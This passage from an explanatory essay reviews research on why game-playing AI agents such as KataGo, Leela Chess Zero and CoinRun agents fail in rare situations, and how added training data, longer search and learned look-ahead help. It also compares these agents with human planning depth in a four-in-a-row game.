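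The averaging is essential because play can cycle forever without it. In rock-paper-scissors, players who respond only to the latest move go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If they respond to the average of past moves instead, too much paper makes scissors the best choice, too much scissors makes rock the best, and the shares gradually even out at a third each. Once the average strategies settle, each is a best response to the other. No opponent can then do better against one than the other already does, so neither can be exploited.

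The proof assumes that the players find the best response among all possible strategies. *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows errors at first, as long as they shrink to zero. This is the assumption that fails in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a practical version of the procedure in which agents learn their responses from sampled games. An agent that learns this way can miss a strong response by never trying it.

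The attack on KataGo shows how large the resulting error can be. The adversary was trained to find a good response to one fixed opponent, and it found one that KataGo's self-play had missed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* points out that such an attack gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since a better adversary might exploit it further.

AlphaZero and KataGo also play against recent networks instead of the average of all their past strategies. Even playing against that average might take too long, since the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021).

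Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, analyse a procedure closer to AlphaZero's. They prove that its largest error in any position shrinks by a constant factor per round if three conditions hold:

1. Exploration reaches a representative set of positions.
2. Search improves the estimates for those positions.
3. The network, after training on them, is about as accurate in every other position.

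KataGo's errors on rings violate the third condition. Shah and colleagues say that fully proving this condition for deep networks seems beyond current techniques. They prove their result for a simpler learner, which estimates a position's value from the most similar positions in its data.

Guaranteeing accuracy in every position can take an extremely large number of samples. If d numbers describe a position, then for any learning method there is some game in which halving the largest error takes roughly 2^(d+2) times as many samples. With d = 10, that is about 4,000 times as many, and describing a Go board with one number per point gives d = 361. Agents can learn Go only because it is more regular than the worst possible game. We have no theorem for determining which regularities a given network has learned or where they stop holding.

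### Positions an opponent can force

An unbeatable strategy must handle every position that an opponent can reach against it, including through moves that look terrible, but it doesn't have to handle other legal positions.

Even a fixed strategy can face a huge number of positions. *Othello is Solved* (2023) estimates that Othello has about 10⁵⁸ possible games, with around 10 choices per move and 58 moves per game. A fixed strategy makes one choice on each of its own 29 turns, but the opponent can choose freely on the other 29. That leaves about 10²⁹ games, though many pass through the same positions.

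A strategy can also avoid some difficult positions. KataGo wouldn't need to evaluate large rings correctly if it never built one, but it does build them, and the way KataGo plays lets an opponent force them. Building a ring isn't itself the losing mistake, because KataGo could usually still win until its last chance to escape is gone.

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) works out what this means for training data. In the paper's example, adapted here so that the players take turns, the first player chooses A or B and the second replies with X or Y. The numbers are the first player's reward, which the second player wants to keep low.

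| First player's move | Reply X | Reply Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | not in the data | 0.75 |

If the missing number is 0, the first player should choose A, because the second player would answer B with X. Perfect play is then A followed by X. If the number is 1, B is better and guarantees 0.75, and perfect play is B followed by Y. The data contain both sequences, so they include perfect play in either case, but they can't be used to tell which case is true, even with a million more copies of the same three results.

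Cui and Du prove that, in general, learning each player's unbeatable strategy requires data that covers it against every possible strategy of the other player, even when the players take turns. For an agent with no opponent, data covering the best strategy is enough. Self-play mostly records how a strategy does against itself, with some random variation, so even perfect self-play could leave out the opponent's replies that show why its moves are right.

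### Does planning escape the bound?

A player who knows the rules could work out what happens after B and X. The coverage bound limits what an agent can learn from examples, and the rules are a separate source of information. A program that searches every continuation to the end of the game plays correctly in positions it has never seen, because it doesn't need a value network.

In Go, the search nearly always stops before the game ends and relies on the value network, so the bound applies to the positions where the search stops. If those positions all contain the same dangerous ring, the search still depends on the network's evaluation of a rare situation. Search can correct the error once it reaches positions that the network judges correctly, such as those after the ring is captured. The adversary takes more than 100 moves to surround a ring, so early in the attack those positions may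 be very far ahead.

Shah and colleagues prove that enough search reduces the value network's error by any chosen factor. But their proof relies on discounting, which shrinks the effect of errors far ahead. With a discount of 0.99 per move, an error 69 moves ahead has half the effect it would have without discounting. AlphaZero counts a win in full however late it comes, so it gets no such reduction. We therefore can't calculate from theory how many visits would be enough to correct a given blunder in Go.

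## Experiments that add rare situations to training

If an agent fails because certain situations were missing from its training, adding them should fix the failure. Researchers have tried this in several games, and it has worked best where a program could generate the missing situations at random.

### New levels of the same game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically endless.

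Some agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on a new level every time. Every agent played for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels repeated each one more often. These success rates are for the better of the two main networks.

| Levels in training | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
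| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

In CoinRun, an agent trained on 100 levels almost never failed on those levels but failed on a third of new ones. Training on more levels closed this gap, even when the total amount of practice stayed the same. The variety needed depends on the game and the network. In a maze game, agents had to train on 64,000 mazes to solve 98% of new ones. In CoinRun, a weaker network solved only 90% of new levels even with unlimited training levels.

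This is strong evidence that missing data caused the failures on new levels. But the coin was at the right end of every level, including the test levels, so the scores can't show whether the agents were heading for the coin or just running right.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

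Such an agent still collects many coins because they often lie in its path. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points above the comparison rate. A raw success rate can therefore make the agent look much better at finding coins than it is. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted how often an agent would have touched it by accident.

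They then trained more agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The network could have learned to go to the coin before, but the ordinary levels didn't require it.

The added levels don't have to cover every possible position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the trained agent then found coins anywhere. This worked less well in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top-right corner, then gradually enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the area was quite large. One likely reason is that going to the corner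 first wastes only a few steps when the cheese is always near it.

The original CoinRun agent had learned two different shortcuts. Its policy had learned to go right, while its value network had learned to recognise the wall at the end of the level. The agent's value estimate was highest next to that wall, and a visible coin did not noticeably change the estimate. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it ran through in all 114 trials and kept going right.

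### Adding situations without knowing which ones are missing

The CoinRun researchers knew what was missing from training. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, tried a remedy that doesn't require this knowledge. They used a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by serving onion soup. Agents trained with a simulated partner could fail just because there were a few extra dishes on the counter.

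As a remedy, the researchers started each training game from a moment in a recorded game between two people. People leave things in odd places, so the agent practiced in kitchens arranged in ways its own play would not have produced. To measure the effect, the researchers wrote tests with an obvious right action, such as picking up a finished soup from the counter or taking over when the partner stops moving.

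Starting from human games raised scores in nearly every test category. The average reward with new simulated partners stayed the same or fell, depending on which kind of partner the agent had trained with. The remedy would have seemed useless or harmful to someone who looked only at the average reward.

It also fell far short of solving the problem, since no trained agent scored above 65% on the tests. A hand-written program that plans its tasks scored 86% on the tests of unusual kitchens and 95% on those of unusual partners, without any training. The comparison isn't fair, because the program's designers had built in what the game is about, but its scores show that the tests can be passed. The trained agents may also have scored low because they had too little practice, with only about 30 recorded games for each new kitchen.

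An algorithm can also search for the situations that the agent handles badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their proposal to train on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Agents that trained on a fixed mix of mazes learned to go to the corner where the cheese usually was. The alternative methods made the rare, informative mazes much more common in training. Agents trained this way went to the corner by mistake less often, and the more advanced methods did better, but no method worked in every case.

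### Ring positions in KataGo's training

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions that he had written by hand, based on the adversary's strategy. KataGo played these games out and learned from the results as usual. Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

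KataGo already used this method for other weaknesses. About 14% of its self-play games start from positions that rarely come up otherwise, including the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that Go programs used to misplay. Tseng and colleagues didn't have these positions when they trained their transformer network. The network misplayed the flying dagger and lost to the professional Ryan Li, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on their project's website. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the opening. Two games are weak evidence, but the results are consistent with KataGo's extra positions having fixed a real weakness.

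Training on the ring positions also helped KataGo against the attack they came from. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo never lost to the original adversary after this training. But the adversary can also train again, and the table shows how often retrained ring adversaries beat successive versions of KataGo, by the number of visits KataGo used per move.

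| KataGo version | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | not reported | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | 91% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | not reported | 75% | 56% |

Between the last two versions, in February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December network to the training data. At 4,096 visits, this cut the ring adversary's win rate from 65% to 3%. But the researchers then trained another adversary, which built a bigger, more oblong ring and produced the results in the last row.

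That adversary needed 293 GPU-days of extra training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), compared with 1,098 for the previous adversary. Even including what it inherited from earlier adversaries, its training used only 9% as much computing power as KataGo's. It also beat older KataGo networks, so the big ring already worked before Wu's additions, but the earlier adversaries had found a different attack first.

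KataGo may have learned something more general from the training than the positions themselves. The retrained adversaries won less often than the original adversary had against the undefended network. The one that attacked the December version nearly always built the same shape inside its ring, perhaps because fewer shapes still worked. The second batch of positions also took effect faster than the first. But Pelrine could still win with rings. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, describes how he beat the December version at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts. With the big ring, he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third try.

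### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found another attack on the December 2023 network by restarting training from an early version of the adversary that hadn't yet learned to build rings. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones at the wrong moment, without using rings.

The attack relies on superko, a rule that prevents endless games by forbidding moves that recreate an earlier board position. Suppose three points lie in a row next to an adversary group that is about to die. KataGo has a stone on the middle point, and the other two are empty.

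1. KataGo plays on the right-hand point. Its two stones now have a single liberty, the left-hand point.
2. The adversary plays on the left-hand point and captures both stones.
3. KataGo would now like to play on the middle point and capture the adversary's new stone. But this would leave one KataGo stone in the middle and an empty point on each side, exactly as before step 1, so superko forbids it.
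4. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary uses its next turn to complete a second eye. The dying group is now safe.

The first move is a gift that would gain nothing even without the superko rule. In one game on the website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It started making such gifts at move 206, when they were still harmless. Its gift at move 344 saved a large adversary group, and another at move 366 lost the game.

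Wu's explanation starts with the differences between versions of superko. Some forbid repeating a position only if it is also the same player's turn. Step 3 would be legal under those, because it was KataGo's turn before the gift and would now be the adversary's. KataGo's network receives information about which moves superko forbids, and it trained with these rules. But when Wu changed the version of the rule in gift positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

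He points out that the version of superko makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape used in the attack comes up fairly often in ordinary games, but the moves come in a different order and the gift does no harm. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised from these cases and never learned that the rule can matter. If so, KataGo had seen the shape many times and lacked only the rare examples in which the usual judgement is wrong, much like a CoinRun agent that has seen thousands of coins, all in the same place.

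Search corrects the error behind the gift attack more easily than a misjudged ring, because the damage comes only two or three moves later. Pelrine managed the attack only when KataGo used one visit per move, and his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

Adding gift positions to training stopped the known attack. The same adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version at 512 visits. It is less clear whether a new variant of the gift attack would work, because the next adversary started from a ring attack and kept building rings.

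### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo may have needed ring games to make up more than a few tenths of a percent of its training. Tseng and colleagues tested a much larger share on a copy of the original, undefended network, which played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. Once the copy stopped improving against the adversary, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat it. They went through this cycle nine times.

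The nine defences together took 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for the attacks. At 256 visits, each defended network quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary plays very badly by normal standards.

The adversary kept finding new kinds of ring. In the second round it put a very large group inside the ring, in the middle rounds a small one, and in the last round a compact diamond. People hardly notice the difference, because the same defence works each time: capture the inner group before the ring is lost. The network's defence did not transfer to new kinds of ring. The ninth adversary beat the final network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

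The researchers also trained two new adversaries that had never played the intermediate networks. One, trained with about 5% of the computing power used to train the final network, won 81% of games against that network at 512 visits. The ring it attacks contains pairs of stones separated by a small gap, which is normally safe because the pairs can be connected in two ways. When the adversary threatens one connection, the network makes the other. This fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The network could have saved the ring by capturing any of several adversary stones.

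At 4,096 visits, this adversary won 4% of games. The other new adversary, which starts by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. So the nine rounds made it harder to find an attack that works against a long search, though the ninth adversary's results show that such attacks still existed.

The defence may also have made the network weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. The researchers had also switched off several of KataGo's usual training features to keep the work simple, which may explain part of the difference. The Overcooked agents that trained with simulated planners as partners also earned a lower average reward.

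The experiment has another weakness as a test of how the amount of training on rare situations affects an agent. In three of the nine rounds (the fifth, sixth and eighth), the adversary made little progress before its training stopped, so the next defence trained against a weak attack.

### A different network without the missing positions

The transformer experiment tested whether changing the network would help without adding rings to training. The original adversary, with no further training, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring.

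Tseng and colleagues note that another team's hybrid of the two network types was more robust but still vulnerable to some ring positions. Neither result shows how a transformer would play after training on as many ring positions as KataGo did. That comparison would better separate the effects of the network from those of the data.

### How many kinds of ring are there?

Training KataGo against known attacks protected it from those attacks but left it vulnerable to new variants. By the standard set out at the start, this suggests that KataGo replaced one faulty way of judging rings of stones with another. But Wu thinks much of the problem is still a lack of data, because there are combinatorially many variants.

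A ring can be large or small, and it can have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may or may not be racing to capture a group outside it. All the groups involved can have different numbers of liberties, and there are several further complications. Just five such features with three options each would give 3⁵ = 243 kinds of ring.

Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play produces them all the time. Wu thinks that too little of what the network learns from these fights carries over to the much rarer rings. That would leave many separate weaknesses. An adversary finds one or two, starts winning, and has little reason to look for more, so KataGo learns about only one or two kinds of ring from the adversary's games.

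Cobbe and colleagues' results suggest that the variety of training examples matters more than their number, which would explain why adding rare situations worked so much better in CoinRun than in the nine-round experiment. CoinRun's training levels lacked only variation in the coin's position, and a program could place the coin anywhere. With 2% of levels changed, the agent saw about 2,000 levels with randomly placed coins. In the nine-round experiment, the network played a huge number of ring games, but they covered only a few kinds of ring.

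A better test would use a program that generates ring positions with all these features chosen at random. Researchers could train KataGo on every kind of ring but one, such as rings without an eye, and then test it on that kind. If KataGo played those positions well, that would mean the earlier training had lacked variety. If it still failed after training on hundreds of other kinds, that would suggest that the network, or the way it learns, is the main obstacle.

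Tseng and colleagues also think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they propose looking for more efficient ways to generate them, which would supply the missing data. Their other proposal is to find training methods that generalise from fewer attacks, which would reduce how much data the program needs.

People need far less training to handle these situations. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could almost always defend against the rings in these experiments. Harder rings might defeat people too. Wu points out that some fights between large groups are difficult even for professionals who have studied them all their lives.

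## Experiments that give the agent more search

Another remedy is to let the program examine more continuations before each move. This takes fewer resources than training on added positions and leaves the network unchanged. In the ring games, KataGo had dozens of turns in which one defensive move would have saved it, so a long enough search ought to find that move. How long it takes depends on how the search divides its visits among possible moves.

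### How search decides what to try next

At each position in the tree, an AlphaZero-style program follows the move a with the highest score

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average evaluation so far of the positions reached through move a, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a), known as the move's prior, is the probability the policy assigns to it. N is the total visits to all moves in that position, n(a) is the visits to this move, and c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely visited.

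Suppose c is 1.5 and only two moves matter. The favoured move has a prior of 0.99, and its value stays at 0.8. The saving move has a prior of 0.01 and starts with a value of 0. As long as every visit goes to the favoured move, the scores are

favoured move: 0.8 + 1.485 × √N / (1 + N)
saving move: 0.015 × √N.

After 100 visits, the favoured move scores 0.95 and the saving move 0.15. After 1,000 visits, the scores are 0.85 and 0.47. The search first tries the saving move after about 3,000 visits, so a search of 800 visits would never try it.

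One visit to the saving move is rarely enough. If that visit also returns a value of 0, n(a) rises to 1 and the move's score halves. The search then visits the move a second time after about 11,800 visits in total, and a tenth time after about 286,000.

Real programs usually try such a move sooner than this. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives a setting for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, in which c grows from 1.25 at the start of a search to about 5.2 after a million visits. Leela Chess Zero gives an untried move a starting value only a little below the current estimate for the position. With the default gap of 0.33, the saving move in the example would get its first visit after about 670 others.

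### The value network also judges the saving move

Even when the search includes the saving move, the agent may not play it, because the same value network evaluates the positions that follow. In the ring games, the network typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at better than 99% whether or not KataGo defended, so the saving move looked no better than a move elsewhere.

Even when the search reaches the capture, the move's average value falls slowly, because every position on the way adds another mistaken evaluation. A 99% chance of winning is 0.98 on the scale from −1 to +1. If a losing move has had 1,000 visits and only ten of them reached the capture, its average is still 0.96. The search then needs many more visits to the capture before the average falls enough to change the choice of move.

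In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) studied the same difficulty in small mazes. They trained an AlphaZero-style agent on an 8 by 8 grid with two walls that each had a gap, then tested it with the gaps moved. The search had an exact model of the new maze, so only the network was out of date.

Suppose the agent faces a gap that has closed. Walking into the wall carries no penalty and leaves the agent in the same position, to which the network still assigns a high value. Only discounting lowers the estimate, and with a discount of 0.99 per step, ten bumps in a row reduce it by less than 10%.

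Tamassia and Böhmer made the agent explore less widely by setting c to 0, so the search always followed the highest value and quickly got deep enough to reveal the problem. They also kept the useful part of the tree from one move to the next, and blocked continuations that returned to a position they had already passed through. Each change helped only modestly, but together they made the agent nearly optimal even with few visits.

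This is encouraging for mazes, where the agent has no opponent and wasted loops are a large part of the problem. It may help less in Go, where the rules already forbid most repetition and the capture of a ring can be many more moves ahead.

### KataGo with up to 10 million visits

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needs to escape the ring attack. They used the original network, before Wu added ring positions to its training.

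| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo. It won 2.7% of games at 4,096 visits per move, 18% at the second-highest setting, and 28% at the highest, which was 10 million visits. The highest setting takes about 2,400 times as much computation as 4,096 visits, and a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, the difference between 18% and 28% could be chance, but the rise from 2.7% is too large for that.

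The adversary used only 600 visits per move. Giving it more visits didn't raise its win rate and may have lowered it. The adversary wins because KataGo misjudges the ring of stones, so looking further ahead doesn't help it.

KataGo still failed with 10 million visits, which should have been enough if too little search were the only problem. Search works better against the gift attack, where the damage comes sooner.

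### Chess puzzles that search solves, and one it doesn't

Leela's chess puzzles separate the two obstacles better, because researchers can check what the policy and the value network each got wrong.

Zhou and Riis describe a position in which White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. Leela's policy gave the sacrifice a probability of 16% and a knight move 61%. The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 visits and found the mate after 15. They also built a position in which pawns imitate a small game of Nim, and there the policy gave 50.4% to a losing move. But the value network gave the correct move a 90.3% chance of winning, and the search corrected the policy after a few visits.

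Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested this on a much larger scale. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's policy ranks a wrong move first, even though its intermediate layers had ranked the right one first. Leela solved none of them without search, because the puzzles were selected for that failure. With search, it found the right first move in 53.7% of them at 8 visits, 92.0% at 128, and 99.1% at 2,048.

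The researchers then replaced the policy with a version read from the second-to-last layer, where the right move often still ranked first, and kept the same value network. This raised the solve rate from 53.7% to 75.3% with 8 visits, but only from 99.1% to 99.3% with 2,048. So a bad prior mostly slows the search down, and a moderately long search makes up for it.

Bad evaluations were harder to overcome with search. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the kind of search that Leela uses in training, which stopped after a median of 861 visits. It missed the solution in 49 puzzles, and in most of these the value network rated the position after the correct move as losing.

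These puzzles suit search unusually well. The value network gave the correct move a higher value than the policy's choice in 97% of them, and the researchers kept only puzzles in which the policy chose all the player's later moves correctly once the first had been played. The 99.1% figure therefore doesn't show how often search corrects Leela's blunders in general.

Zhou and Riis describe a case in which a large search failed. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves, starting with a rook move, but Leela had not found the winning sequence after visiting over a million positions. Zhou and Riis note that the alpha-beta search used by conventional chess engines would typically find such a mate almost at once. Alpha-beta search discards a move only when the move provably can't affect the result, so it doesn't depend on a policy to suggest the right one.

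The search probably went wrong after the first move, since a low prior on that move can't explain this failure. Leela's policy gave the winning rook move 16.5%, its second-highest probability, and the value network rated it almost level with the policy's top move, so the selection formula should have led the search to try it within the first few visits. The winning continuation may need a later move with a very low prior, or pass through positions that the value network underrates. One such move is enough to keep the search from finding a mate, however many visits the first move gets.

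### Planners with a perfect simulator

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) compared A2C, a model-free agent that learned from the screen, with six programs that relied on planning alone. The comparison used four small games with misleading rewards. The planners could simulate the exact result of any action, but had only 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

In DeceptiCoins, the player chooses between a nearby path with a few coins and a more distant one with more, and can't turn back. In Invest, the player gives points to a banker and gets more back later. In Flower, flowers are worth more if the player lets them grow. In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints earns a point, and the tenth kills the player and takes away 20 points.

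| Game | Worst planner | Best planner | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, largest level | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Invest | 1.0 | 190.1 | 69.6 |
| Flower | 6.8 | 605.0 | 228.9 |
| WaferThinMints | −5.2 | 8.8 | −6.2 |

At least one planner beat A2C in each game, but no planner was best in all of them. In Invest, five of the six planners scored below A2C. Investing lowers the score immediately and raises it 30 to 90 time steps later, so a planner that searches only a few steps ahead finds the loss but not the gain.

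A2C failed differently, learning to use only the banker with the shortest delay. After each investment, it walked to a far corner and waited. The walk took about as long as the payment took to arrive, and the agent seems to have learned that touching the corner produced the money. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which repeated whatever they had been doing when a machine happened to feed them.

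In Flower, A2C's score fell as it got better at the game's basic skill, because it collected the flowers too quickly for them to grow. The planners mostly scored higher, but perhaps only because they collected the flowers more slowly.

The planner that did best in Invest scored −2.7 in WaferThinMints, which should be easy for a planner because simulating one step shows that the tenth mint is fatal. The program learns general rules as it plays and increasingly relies on them instead of the simulator, as it did here. This is risky in a game where the first nine mints are good and the tenth is fatal.

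The planners don't learn from training data, so gaps in that data can't explain most of their failures. Too little planning time is the most likely cause in Invest and DeceptiCoins, but nobody tested this by giving the planners more time. Bontrager and colleagues describe their comparison of the planners with A2C as "apples and oranges".

### Networks that look ahead without a search

A network might do some planning within a single evaluation, in which case "no search" doesn't mean "no planning".

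Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves without search but a weaker network doesn't. In these puzzles, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a second move. A simple classifier used the network's activity while it was choosing the first move to predict the second move's destination square, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of classifier was 15% accurate on a network with random weights.

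A classifier can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also replaced the network's activity on the square where the second move would land with activity from a slightly altered position. This made the network less likely to choose the correct first move, by about as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activity on other squares generally had a much smaller effect.

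They also cut single connections, including one number in the twelfth layer that carries information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. The network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position, yet in over 10% of puzzles, setting this one to zero did at least as much damage as a drop from 50% to 18%.

Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so their results don't show that Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

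The network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on their 8,648 failed puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, but the last layers then switched the choice to another move, usually a safer one. In 87% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, but in 68% Leela chose a quiet move.

The researchers tested whether a preference for safety was to blame by adjusting the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Without search or retraining, the adjusted network solved 71.7% of the puzzles Leela had failed, but it also failed some that Leela had solved. Safe play is sensible in ordinary games, and these positions probably never came up in training. The network seems to have relied on a shortcut, even though it had also worked out the right answer.

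The other well-studied case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck by pushing one into a corner. An agent called DRC has no model of the game but runs its network several times before each action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that the planned route of each box can be read from the network square by square. These plans became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before it moved.

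The researchers then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. They edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of the box levels. Random edits of similar size worked at most about a third of the time. They also give examples of the agent revising its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which never happened in training.

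The edits are strong evidence that DRC forms sequences of actions and acts on them. Whether DRC also evaluates them, as even the looser definition of planning requires, is less certain. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a similar agent sometimes revised its plan, but saw no sign that it held several plans at once or had a mechanism for choosing between them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later explained much of how such a network represents and builds its plan.

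Planning inside a network is still limited by the situations covered in training, because the network learned to plan from the same training as everything else. Such planning may work in some unfamiliar positions and fail in others, as Leela's does.

### When the program has to learn the rules

Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero searches without the rules of the game. It uses a learned model that predicts the reward, policy and value after each imagined action. This model can also be wrong in rare situations, which gives the search another way to fail.

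The effect of longer searches depends on the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), MuZero played Go better as its searches grew longer, up to about 100 times the length used in training. In Atari games, it trained with 50 visits per search. Its play improved up to 100 visits, then levelled off and got slightly worse. The paper attributes this to MuZero's model probably being less accurate for Atari than for Go.

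He et al. measured the accuracy of MuZero's model in three simple environments, including Breakout, by comparing the rewards it predicted for sequences of actions with the actual rewards. The errors grew as the actions became less like those in MuZero's training, which limits how much planning with the model can improve on what the agent already does.

The policy's prior reduces the damage from the model's errors by steering the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In a rare situation, a strong prior steers the search away from an unusual move that would save the game, but a weak one lets the search follow continuations that the model predicts badly. AlphaZero and KataGo face only the first problem, because they search using the game's actual rules.

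Planning may also matter less during play than during training. According to He and colleagues, earlier work on MuZero found that planning mainly helped the policy learn, and that searching before each action added little in most of the environments tested. But in their own three environments, this search helped substantially. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) concludes that planning alone is not enough for strong generalisation.

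### When a longer search is likely to help

Search is most likely to correct a blunder if the consequences appear within a few moves, the program has the exact rules, and the value network judges the resulting positions correctly. Most of Leela's failed puzzles met all three conditions, and Leela solved nearly all of them when given a couple of thousand search visits. In the ring games, KataGo had the exact rules, but the capture was often many moves away and the value network misjudged most of the positions leading up to it.

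Sandmann and colleagues replaced one policy with another, which suggests a useful experiment on KataGo. Researchers could raise the prior probability of the saving move in ring positions and leave the value network unchanged. If KataGo then defended with a few hundred visits, its main problem would be that it doesn't consider the move. If it still played elsewhere, the problem would be its evaluation, and making up for that with more search would take a lot of computation.

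People examine far fewer positions than any of these programs, so someone who sees that a ring of stones is in danger isn't searching more than KataGo does.

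## Experiments on how people play familiar and new games

People look ahead when they play, and psychologists have tried to measure how far. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a variant of tic-tac-toe in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many to memorise.

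### How far practised players look ahead

The researchers could not observe people's planning directly, so they wrote a program that chooses moves the way they think people do. They then adjusted its settings to match each player's moves as closely as possible. For each move, the program does the following.

1. It ignores some of the patterns on the board at random, to imitate lapses of attention.
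2. It scores positions by counting the remaining patterns, with a weight for each kind, and adds some random noise.
3. It keeps extending whichever line of play looks best for both sides so far, and drops moves that score badly.
4. It stops at a random point and plays the best move it has found.

The player's planning depth is the length of the program's best line when the search stops, counting both players' moves.

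The program predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, and versions without a search did worse. Matching moves doesn't prove that the players were planning, but eye tracking adds some independent evidence. Players tended to look at the squares that the program's search visited, with a correlation of 0.54.

Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their average rating rose by 90 Elo points, enough to win about 63% of games against an opponent they had previously matched. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 46 of those points to fewer lapses of attention and 36 to deeper planning. The pattern weights got slightly worse, which lowered the rating by about 7 points, and the remaining 15 or so points are unexplained. Planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. It grew by nearly one move over 100 games among 1,000 people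 who played for fun on a mobile app.

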